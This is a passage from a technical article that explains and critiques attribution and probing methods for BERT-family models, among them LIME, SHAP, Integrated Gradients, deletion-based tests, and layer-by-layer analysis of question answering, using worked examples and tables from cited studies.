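No sum of coefficients can match all four outputs, because "good" raises the probability by 0.4 on its own but lowers it by 0.2 after "not". LIME instead chooses the coefficients that fit the weighted outputs best. With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each one-word copy and 0.1 for the empty copy, the coefficients are −0.68 for "not" and −0.08 for "good".

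Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players and applied it to a model's inputs. Their method, SHAP, treats words as players. Start with an empty text, add the words one at a time, and credit each word with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so a word's score is its average credit over all possible orders. For a text with a set $N$ of $d$ words, the score of word $i$ is

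$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word $i$. In the example, "good" changes the output by +0.4 if it arrives first and by −0.2 if it arrives second, so it scores +0.1. "Not" scores the average of −0.2 and −0.8, which is −0.5.

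SHAP gives "good" a positive score and LIME gives it a negative one, although both used the same four outputs. They differ only in how much weight they give each copy. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's returns the SHAP scores if it uses one particular set of weights, which are equally high for nearly empty and nearly complete copies. For a 20-word text, a copy with one word or 19 words has a weight of 0.05, while a copy with ten words has a weight of about one millionth. LIME gives high weight only to nearly complete copies, so it describes what happens close to the original text, where "good" follows "not" and slightly lowers the output.

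SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the output and a reference value. Here the reference is the output for the empty text, so the scores add up to 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. More often, the reference is the model's average prediction, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to this difference, and here the two add up to −0.76. Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one set of scores has this property together with two others they considered desirable. But the proof takes $v(S)$ as given. Someone still has to choose whether to delete a missing word, replace it with a mask token or average over other words that might have stood there, and the scores depend on that choice.

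Exact SHAP scores require the model's output for every possible subset of words, more than a million for a 20-word sentence, so programs use only a sample of them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the usual approximation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence usually are not. LIME also samples its altered copies of the sentence, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling and other choices make its scores uncertain in ways a single heatmap doesn't show.

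These methods can still reveal large faults in a model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) retells an example in which a classifier (not BERT) sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 92.4% accuracy. LIME's highlights showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset, so it would have failed on other texts about religion. A developer doesn't need exact scores to see that the highlighted words are unrelated to the topic.

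### Scores from gradients

Because BERT turns each token into 768 numbers, one can also calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in any of them. This is the gradient, and the simplest attribution methods use it directly or multiply it by the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why this can fail, using a network with one input. The network's output equals the input $x$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though changing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

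Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. The program moves from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ in a straight line and calculates the gradient at many points on the way. The score of input number $i$ is its average gradient along this line, multiplied by how far that number moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

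Here $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. For BERT, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its 768 numbers. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to come within 5% of the exact value.

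The scores always add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i\text{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

This is called completeness. It holds because the gradients measure how the output changes at each point along the line, and these small changes add up to the total change. A developer can use it to check the calculation. If the output is 0.9 for a review and 0.2 for the baseline, the token scores must add up to 0.7.

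Completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the model's output is close to zero, and suggest a vector of zeros for text. Ye and colleagues report that people typically use mask or padding tokens in question answering. They also mention a worry specific to language. A point halfway between the vector for a mask and the vector for "detention" is not the vector of any word, so the method depends on how BERT responds to inputs it could never receive.

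Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Others later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only Integrated Gradients meets. These proofs are useful to people who already want a method that meets those conditions, but they can't establish whether a given BERT model relied on a highlighted word.

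### Equal scores for different models

Consider a model with two inputs that multiplies them, $f(x,y)=xy$, and take the input $(2,3)$, where the output is 6. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the line runs through the points $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x$ is the current value of $y$, so

$$\text{IG}_x=2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3,\qquad \text{IG}_y=3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3$$

These are the scores for the same input under different methods and baselines:

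| Method | Baseline | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| SHAP | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |

Gradient times input gives scores that add up to twice the output. The other methods satisfy completeness, but none of the rows shows that the two inputs matter only jointly, since the output is zero if either input is zero. A second model, $g(x,y)=1.5x+y$, also outputs 6 at $(2,3)$, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ again gives 3 and 3. But setting $x$ to zero lowers the output to 3 in this model and to 0 in the first. A reader couldn't tell the two models apart from these scores alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

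This is why highlights on the detention question can't show whether a model compared "UK" in the question with "UK" in the passage or reacted to each occurrence separately.

The table's last row shows the effect of the baseline. If $x$ is already 2 at the baseline, only $y$ changes, so $y$ gets all the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that both attributions are valid because they answer different questions. Methods can also differ when the baseline is the same. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs and these are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while SHAP gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised this example, call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

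Disagreement is common on real models as well. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Impossibility theorems about attribution methods suggest that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey conclude that researchers should publish the baseline and the other choices along with the heatmap. That would help readers understand why two heatmaps differ, but it wouldn't show which one to act on.

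### Testing highlights by deleting them

If highlighted words really determined the output, removing them should change it. In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues built two versions of this idea into ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a label for text $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted words, and let $x\setminus r$ be the text without them. Then

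$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, and should be low.

Suppose a model gives "a dull, lifeless waste of time" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and a method highlights "waste". With that word alone, the probability is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05, which is very good. Without it, the probability is still 0.85, because "dull" and "lifeless" are enough, so comprehensiveness is only 0.10, which looks poor. The model may well have used "waste", but comprehensiveness can't show this when other words support the same prediction.

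The more serious objection is that the shortened texts are unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised it for images with altered pixels, where the output may change because the network was never trained on such an input, not because the altered part was important. They relied on axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the altered data, the model and the attribution method. The problem is no smaller for BERT. Pre-training replaces about 12% of the tokens with masks, and fine-tuning usually uses complete texts, but deletion tests often remove most of a sentence. In question answering, Ye and colleagues observe that masking part of a question can leave nonsense, and nobody knows what the model should do with it.

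A deletion test also favours methods that work by deletion. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from shortened texts, so a good result partly shows that they can predict how the model behaves on such texts. Predicting this behaviour has some value, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at its output for the complete text.

### Sentiment models under the deletion test

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned a BERT model on each of four sentiment datasets (two of film reviews, one of tweets and one of restaurant reviews). They compared four ways of scoring the words: the plain gradient, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention tracing. They didn't include LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions,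 then repeats this down to the input. Attention tracing does the same, but uses only the attention weights.

Wu and Ong took texts that the models had classified correctly and removed words in order of their scores. Accuracy fell steadily for the two gradient methods and relevance propagation, with similar curves. For attention tracing, it fell about as slowly as when they removed words at random. In the film reviews, the words with the highest average scores under both gradient methods included "mess", "disturbing" and "slick". Attention tracing also gave high scores to "repetitive", "lacks" and "stupid", but ranked "in" among the top five. Tracing attention weights through all the layers therefore doesn't seem to make them a good explanation, at least in this simple form, which leaves out the residual connections.

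They also trained each model a second time with a different random initialisation and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 for the three better methods and from 0.73 to 0.85 for attention tracing. All four methods also gave strongly correlated scores to the same words across the four datasets. Attention tracing was fairly consistent even though it was almost useless for finding the words that affected accuracy, so a consistent explanation may still be wrong.

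*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes a newer method for BERT and reports much better results. To remove features unrelated to the label, the method takes the hidden states of the text being explained and subtracts those of a reference text for which the model gives the label a probability below 0.001. It then multiplies the difference by the gradient and by the average attention to each token, and adds up the results over all layers. For the review "It is very slow.", which BERT classified as negative, an earlier method missed "slow", while Contrast-CAT gave it the highest score.

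The main measure used to test Contrast-CAT averages the drop in probability as a program removes between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones. On the SST-2 film reviews, Contrast-CAT scored 0.654, compared with 0.463 for the next-best method and 0.386 for attention weights from the last layer. On the longer IMDb reviews, the figures were 0.738, 0.644 and 0.335.

However, Contrast-CAT also uses deletion to choose its explanations. For each text, it makes a map for each of up to 30 references, runs a deletion test on every map, and averages those that score at least one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that leaves about five of the 30. A method that selects its explanations with one deletion test will naturally do well on another. The main comparison also leaves out LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so the margin over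 the next-best method doesn't show how Contrast-CAT compares with the methods most people use.

In the experiments with different references, the SST-2 score fell from 0.654 to 0.089 when the references came from the same class as the text. The reference plays much the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, and the choice of reference can determine whether the method finds anything.

They also compared each method's ranking of the tokens for the predicted label with its ranking for a different label. For raw attention weights, the correlation was 1.00 on every dataset, because the weights are the same whichever label one wants to explain. Raw attention maps therefore can't separate evidence for "positive" from evidence for "negative".

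### Highlights when there is nothing to find

Researchers can avoid the problems of deletion by building a task where they already know the right explanation. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, a larger and more recent encoder, on 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset used only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the third contained 20 different punctuation marks in random order. Because the labels were random, the models had nothing to learn and did no better than guessing.

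Kamp and colleagues applied six attribution methods to ten separately trained copies of each model and recorded the highest-scoring token in each of the 1,000 test sequences. Over so many sequences, an unbiased method should pick each of the 20 positions about equally often. They measured the departure from this with a distance that is 0 for an even spread and 1 for the greatest possible difference. These are some of the distances for position:

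| Method and model | "table", "the" and full stops | Full stops and commas | 20 punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, BERT | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Plain gradient, ModernBERT | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, BERT | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Average of six methods, BERT | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Average of six methods, ModernBERT | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

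The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in most cases. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it overwhelmingly selected the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients selected positions more evenly but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT generally showed less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens, so a newer encoder doesn't make the highlights more reliable in every respect.

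An uneven spread may come from the model rather than the method. A model trained on noise might really respond more to the first token, in which case a method that highlights that token is right. Kamp and colleagues try to separate the model's effect from the method's by comparing methods on the same models. The methods differed, so at least some of them must have added their own bias. The method furthest from the others was also the furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons of position and in four of six comparisons of tokens. Kamp and colleagues suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. That seems a sensible rule of thumb, but if five methods are close to even, a sixth that is far from them will almost inevitably be far from even too.

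Neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency revealed any of this. On the punctuation dataset, both were close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased plain gradient. Kamp and colleagues took this as a sign that the models relied on nothing in the input, but it could also be a result of how they calculated the scores. They measured the probability of the correct label, and the correct labels were random. If deleting a token always made a model favour one label, the probability of the correct label would rise in half of the examples and fall in the other half, so the average would be zero even if the token had a large effect.

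Their other task was to decide whether a text described causes and effects, and here the models scored above 0.98 on F1. Each positive example joined three sentences that all contained a causal expression such as "because" or "depend on". The test set included every set of three sentences in all six orders, so each sentence appeared twice in each position. If one sentence had the strongest expression, the top-scoring token should therefore fall equally often in the first, middle and last sentence. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last, especially in texts without causal expressions, though this bias was smaller than on the random sequences. LIME's choices for BERT were mostly sensible verbs such as "increases" and "influence". Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT picked some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and words about the topic, such as "climate". Since the models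 performed so well and had clear causal words to use, a user who saw a highlighted comma would have good reason to suspect the method.

### Names, context and relations

Another check is possible in relation classification, where a person can judge whether the highlighted words are enough to establish the relation. Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents*, trained RoBERTa to label relations in ACE 05, a set of news articles, online discussions and telephone transcripts. They then looked for each sentence's "semantic extent", the smallest part that led the model to its decision.

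Klöser and colleagues began with only the two entities and added words in a fixed order, whereas most deletion methods begin with the full sentence. They stopped when the model confidently gave the same label as for the full sentence. For example, a person who sees only "He" and "NBC Entertainment" can't tell whether he works there or is visiting. Adding "at" still leaves this unclear until "worked" is added too. Two annotators worked through 220 examples the same way, asking for more words until they could choose a label.

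The annotators usually needed some context, but RoBERTa often reached its final label from the two entities alone. It was more confident in these cases (0.94 on average, compared with 0.82 for the rest) and more often right. So the entities are strong evidence in this dataset, in line with the earlier experiments on swapped names. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, who could ask for another word without penalty, whereas the model had to choose a label every time.

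A model that can label a relation from the entities alone may still use the rest of the sentence when it is available. To test this, Klöser and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the context so that the same two entities stood in a different relation. For example, "wife" and "one" might appear first in "the wife of one of my friends" and then in a sentence about two coworkers. RoBERTa changed its label in 41% of the rewritten sentences for pairs it had previously labelled from the entities alone, and in 84% for pairs where it had needed context. So when the entities were enough, the model often ignored the context, but not always. These figures come from only 12 entity pairs in each group, with ten rewritten sentences per pair, and they vary widely between pairs.

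Input reduction, a standard method, largely missed the pattern. It uses gradients to remove the least important words one at a time for as long as the label stays the same. The two entities alone were enough in many cases, but the method hardly ever reduced the input to just those two and usually stopped with more words left than the model needed.

Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues (2020), in *Relation Extraction with Explanation*, studied which sentence models older than BERT use when several sentences mention the same two entities but only some state the relation. They compared four measures of a sentence's importance with annotators' judgements, using a rank correlation where 1 means full agreement. How well attention weights matched the annotators depended on the model. For confident correct predictions by one model, attention reached 0.69, while the plain gradient, gradient times input and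 removing the sentence reached between 0.16 and 0.20. For a second model, attention reached only 0.26, slightly below gradient times input at 0.29.

Agreement with annotators tests plausibility, so low agreement could mean that the measure was poor or that the model had used the wrong sentence. When they replaced the names in the text with types such as "person", which forced the models to look at the rest of the sentence, agreement rose for all four measures and both models. Since only the models' input and training had changed, at least some of the earlier disagreement probably came from the models relying on the names.

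### Two documentaries

Ye and colleagues tested attribution methods against RoBERTa's actual behaviour. One of their examples was the film question described earlier, which the model answered "yes" whether the passage said "documentary" or "romance". For the original passage, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", and so did DiffMask, a method that learns which tokens it can hide without changing the output. The edited passages show that the model had not compared the two words, although the high scores suggest that it had.

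The highlights may be accurate in a narrow sense. Integrated Gradients compares "documentary" with a meaningless baseline, and the model may need a genre word in that position. "Romance" works just as well. The scores would then correctly measure the effect of having "documentary" instead of a blank token, but the user wants to know what the model would output if the film were of a different genre.

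Ye and colleagues turned this into a general test. They begin with a hypothesis, such as "the model compares the two properties", and check it by writing realistic variations of an example. A program then predicts the result using only the attribution scores for the original example. For the film question, it adds up the scores of the two "documentary" tokens, and if the total is above some threshold, it predicts that the answer will change. This resembles the experiments in which people predicted a model's output, except that a fixed rule makes the prediction.

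The first of their three sets of examples had 50 yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, in which they replaced the properties being compared, as in the film question. The second had 50 HotpotQA questions that required two steps, such as identifying someone's father and then finding what he was voted to be. To these they added a sentence that fitted only the main part of the question. One question asked which government position a certain woman held, and the model switched its answer to "United States secretary" after they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton, a different woman. For this second set, the program predicted a switch if the main part of the question had a large share of the total score. The third set had 276 SQuAD questions with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. The program predicted that the model would not be misled by these if the names and numbers in the question had high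 scores.

Ye and colleagues expected methods that score pairs of tokens to do better, since answering a question involves matching parts of it with parts of the passage. One such method, attention attribution, applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to the attention weights. If $A$ contains all the attention weights for an input $D$, the scores are

$$\text{ATTR}(A)=A\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(D,\alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha$$

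where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The baseline is a network with no attention at all, and the program gradually turns all the weights up to their real values. Adding up the scores over heads and layers gives one number for each pair of tokens. This makes more sense than reading off the weights, because a large weight with no effect on the output gets a score near zero. However, weights in the higher layers normally depend on what happens in the lower ones, so scaling all of them together creates an unnatural state. Ye and colleagues therefore changed one layer at a time and let the others adjust as usual. (Applying Integrated Gradients to the hidden states of each layer is a different technique, which shows how the important words change between layers.)

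The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The top two rows show the results of always predicting the more common outcome and of using only the model's confidence.

| Method | Scores | HotpotQA, yes or no | HotpotQA, two steps | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | none | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | none | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | tokens | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
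| SHAP | tokens | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | tokens | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | tokens | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago | pairs | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | pairs | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Attention attribution, one layer at a time | pairs | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Attribution scores contain some information about how the model will behave. LIME and SHAP beat the model's own confidence on all three sets, by 7 to 10 points. The layer-by-layer method was the best on each set, with a large lead on the yes-or-no questions, which depend most directly on a comparison.

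The general claim that scoring pairs of tokens works better than scoring single tokens has weaker support. Archipelago also scores pairs, but it judges a pair by masking almost everything else, and it did worse than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on every question set. Ordinary attention attribution also did worse than all three on the yes-or-no questions. On the two-step questions, the best pairwise method led SHAP by 2 points, or one question out of 50. Ye and colleagues also measured how well each method ranks the examples without a fixed threshold. By that measure, the best pairwise method's lead over SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the two-step questions was not statistically significant, but its lead over all the single-token methods on adversarial SQuAD was.

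All the percentages are somewhat optimistic, because each method used the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy on the same examples. A developer with a new question wouldn't know that threshold. The developer would also need a hypothesis and a rule for turning scores into a prediction, which a user who just looks at the colours doesn't have. Ye and colleagues had to write a different rule for each kind of question.

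Ye and colleagues also reordered the paragraphs, which often changed the answer. They suspect that the model had learned to favor answers in certain positions. No attribution method in their comparison could have shown a user this, because the methods score the words of the passage, and reordering paragraphs doesn't change which words it contains.

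## What happens from layer to layer when BERT answers a question?

Attribution scores connect the words of a passage to the answer but leave out the layers in between. Anyone who runs the model can save each token's hidden state after every layer. In BERT-base, this gives 13 vectors per token, including the one that enters the first layer, but a person can't interpret a vector's 768 numbers just by reading them. To find out what the vectors contain, researchers have trained probes (small classifiers) on them, plotted them in two dimensions, and calculated how much each one matters to the answer.

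### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 4 holds information about entity types. She freezes the model so that its weights can't change, and runs it on thousands of sentences in which people have labelled the names. For each name, she saves the hidden state from layer 4 together with the label, such as "country" for "Ireland". She then trains a probe to predict the label from the hidden state alone. The simplest probe is linear:

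$$p=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $A$ is a learned matrix with one row per label, and $b$ is a learned list of constants. If the probe labels new names correctly, layer 4 contains information about entity types that a simple formula can extract. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is easiest to extract.

Researchers must freeze BERT while training the probe. Otherwise, training would change the hidden states to suit the labels, and the probe would measure what BERT can learn about entities rather than what it already represents. Researchers usually give the probe only the vectors of the words it has to label, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

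### Grammar before meaning, on average

Traditional language software worked out linguistic labels in a fixed order, starting with parts of speech. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They probed BERT before any fine-tuning, using eight kinds of label, including parts of speech, grammatical structure, entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference.

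Information about one word can be spread over several layers, so they didn't probe each layer separately. They trained a series of probes, giving the first only the input vectors, the next layer 1 as well, and so on up to the top. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in F1 from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" for a kind of label is

$$\bar{E}_{\Delta}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

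Suppose a probe has an F1 of 60 with the input vectors alone, and 80, 88, 90 and 90 as it gains access to layers 1 to 4. The gains are 20, 8, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (20 + 16 + 6) / 30 = 1.4. Tenney and colleagues also trained a probe with access to all the layers, let it learn a weight for each one, and calculated the average layer under those weights.

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was similar in BERT-base and BERT-large. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

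The two measures gave different depths, though. In BERT-large, the largest gains usually came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow cues are enough for many examples, while the hard ones need more layers. In one dataset, the input vectors alone were enough to predict 89% of part-of-speech labels correctly. It would therefore be misleading to say that BERT handles a task "in" a particular layer.

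The order can also differ for a single sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes for the lower layers label "toronto" as a place. Once the probes detect that "toronto" is what "he" smoked, the label changes to an organisation, which is correct because "toronto" refers to a sports team. Here information about meaning helps to correct a simpler decision, the reverse of the traditional order.

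Layer numbers may not carry over to other models either. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied the same method to a Dutch and a multilingual BERT model, and the useful layers came earlier in the multilingual one. Palikhe and colleagues add that this kind of probing doesn't explain why a layer specialises in a particular property.

### The detention question in four phases

The BERT models that Tenney and colleagues probed had never been trained to answer questions. Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three question-answering datasets, SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI, and examined the hidden states at every layer. bAbI is a set of artificial stories with a vocabulary of about 230 words. To answer the bAbI question "What is Emily afraid of?", the model has to combine two sentences from the story, "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats".

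They trained probes for five tasks:

- naming the type of an entity
- deciding whether two mentions refer to the same thing
- naming the relation between two entities
- naming the type of a question, such as one that asks for a place or a number
- deciding whether a sentence contains facts needed to answer the question (a "supporting fact")

Each probe was a small two-layer neural network that used the hidden states of one BERT layer at a time. For comparison, van Aken and colleagues trained the same probes on BERT models without fine-tuning.

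They also drew maps of the tokens in individual examples, using principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in which the vectors differ most and plots each token by its position along the top two. Reducing 768 numbers to two loses a lot of information, so they checked that a clustering program found similar groups in the full vectors. (They give the length of BERT-base's vectors as 512, but it is 768.)

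On the layer 2 map, the tokens of the detention question and its passage cluster by topic, with one group about schools and another about countries. Older word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, produce similar groups. The probes for entities, coreference and relations do poorly in these early layers.

In the middle layers, "detention" clusters with "schools", "countries" and the names of countries where schools use it. These words differ in topic, but the passage connects them. In the bAbI story, "Emily" is likewise close to "wolf" and "Wolves". Probes for entities, coreference and relations become more accurate through these layers, and they can detect entity types first.

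In the higher layers, the question's tokens move into the same area as the tokens of the passage's first sentence, which contains the answer. The probe for supporting facts also performs best in these layers.

In the last layer, "detention" stands apart and most of the other tokens have merged into one or more large clusters. Most of the general probes do worse here because the vectors now mainly serve to mark the answer. This separation is to be expected, since the output head scores each token by multiplying its final vector by the start vector $S$ and the end vector $E$, and fine-tuning therefore has to make the answer token's vector distinguishable from the others. The earlier phases are more informative because the design doesn't require them.

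However, tokens from the detention question and the passage's first sentence might be close together on the maps just because the words are nearly the same. Both contain "common", "UK" and "Ireland", and "punishment" differs from "punishments" by one letter. Van Aken and colleagues say that matching words and identifying entities are enough to answer this question. In another SQuAD example, the tokens at layer 7 were grouped by sentence, which they attribute to the position vectors added before the first layer. So a cluster may reflect where words are in the text as well as what they mean.

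### What fine-tuning changes, and what a wrong answer looks like

Fine-tuning hardly affected the probes for entities, coreference and relations, so BERT must have acquired most of this information in pre-training. For question types, however, the probe did better from layer 5 on with the model fine-tuned on SQuAD than with the original BERT, and worse with the bAbI model. Recognising that a question asks for a number or a person helps in SQuAD, whereas in bAbI the model can often find the answer from the fixed sentence patterns. This is some of the better evidence in the study, since only the fine-tuning differed between the models compared.

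Other researchers also found that fine-tuning changes the lower layers little. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compared the hidden states of a SQuAD model with those of the original BERT and found differences mainly in the top layers, whereas training on grammatical dependencies changed BERT from layer 4 or 5 upwards. According to *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), even the higher layers change only slightly, and linguistic information isn't lost. In the last few layers of the HotpotQA model, however, the probes for entities and coreference did much worse than on the original BERT.

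HotpotQA was also the hardest of the three datasets for BERT. The model scored 56.8 when the passage included distracting paragraphs, compared with 87.9 on SQuAD. The probe for supporting facts never reached high accuracy on HotpotQA, and in the first five layers it gave every sentence the more common label. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the model failed because it couldn't identify the relevant sentences. This is plausible, but a weak probe result can also mean that the model encoded the information in a form the probe couldn't extract.

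In one SQuAD example, the model wrongly answered "lectures". The map showed the question's tokens grouped with the sentence containing "lectures", while the sentence with the right answer didn't stand out. A developer who saw this would know that the model had chosen the wrong sentence rather than misjudged where the answer ended.

A user who doesn't know the right answer would learn less from the maps, because when the model is confident, a wrong answer goes through the same phases as a right one, only around the wrong sentence. The maps look different mainly when the model is unsure, which the user could check with much less work by looking at its confidence score. In those cases, most tokens stay in a single cluster, or the topic groups of the early layers persist.

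### Which words still matter at each layer

Ramnath and colleagues measured importance instead of closeness. They applied Integrated Gradients, which compares an input with a baseline, to each layer in turn. For layer $\ell$, they treated the vectors entering that layer as the input and everything above as the model:

$$p(\text{start},\text{end})=f_\ell\bigl(E_{\ell-1}(P),\,E_{\ell-1}(Q)\bigr)$$

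where $E_{\ell-1}(P)$ and $E_{\ell-1}(Q)$ are the vectors of the passage and the question when they reach layer $\ell$. The baseline was a vector of zeros. For each word in the passage, they combined the scores of its 768 numbers into one positive number.

They did this for BERT-base models fine-tuned on SQuAD and on DuoRC, a harder dataset whose passages average 500 words. They then looked at the five most important passage words at each layer and counted answer words, words that also occur in the question, and words within five places of the answer. These are the percentages for some of the layers, which they number from 0 to 11:

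| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question | SQuAD: near the answer | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 35.1 | 17.9 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 40.4 | 8.5 |
| 11 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 44.4 | 6.0 |

Words from the question become less important in later layers and answer words more important, though not steadily. One SQuAD question asks why the football club Polonia was relegated in 2013, and the answer is "disastrous financial situation". Words from the answer score highly for importance in the first three layers and the last three, and "Polonia", "relegated" and "because" also do in the first three. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the model connects the question with the passage in its early layers and strengthens the prediction in its later ones.

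The score at layer 0 measures how much a word's input vector affects the final output through all twelve layers. The answer word's vector is bound to affect the answer, so the 27% for answer words at this layer doesn't mean that BERT finds the answer before any attention has taken place. The trend across layers is more informative than the score at any one layer.

### "Eight" and "four"

Questions that ask "how many" or "how much" gave a more puzzling result. One asks how many times the Broncos have played in the Super Bowl, and the passage describes them as one of four teams that have made eight appearances. For 799 such questions in SQuAD, Ramnath and colleagues calculated what share of the numbers in the passage were among its five most important words. This share rose from 5.6% at layer 0 to 15.5% at layer 11, although one would expect the wrong numbers to matter less in later layers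 as the model rules them out. The model still gave exactly the right answer to 87.35% of these questions.

Part of the increase may come from the answer itself, which is also a number, and the description of the count doesn't say that they left it out. The output head provides another reason, because its softmax makes a higher score for one token lower the probability of all the others. If $P_i$ is the probability that the answer starts at token $i$, and $s_j$ is the score of a different token $j$, then

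$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial s_j}=-P_iP_j$$

Suppose "eight" has a probability of 0.8, "four" has 0.15 and an irrelevant word has 0.001. A small rise in the score of "four" then lowers the probability of "eight" 150 times as much as the same rise for the irrelevant word. "Four" can therefore be important because it is the strongest rival to "eight". Ramnath and colleagues' importance scores are always positive, so a word that counts against the answer looks the same as one that supports it.

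Ramnath and colleagues also mapped this example with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. By layer 9, "eight" had separated from most other words, but it stayed close to "four" at every layer. They couldn't find the layer where the model distinguishes the two.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each final vector has only two numbers and the start vector is $S=(0,2)$:

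| Token | Vector | Start score |
|---|---|---|
| "eight" | (10, 3) | 6 |
| "four" | (10, 1) | 2 |
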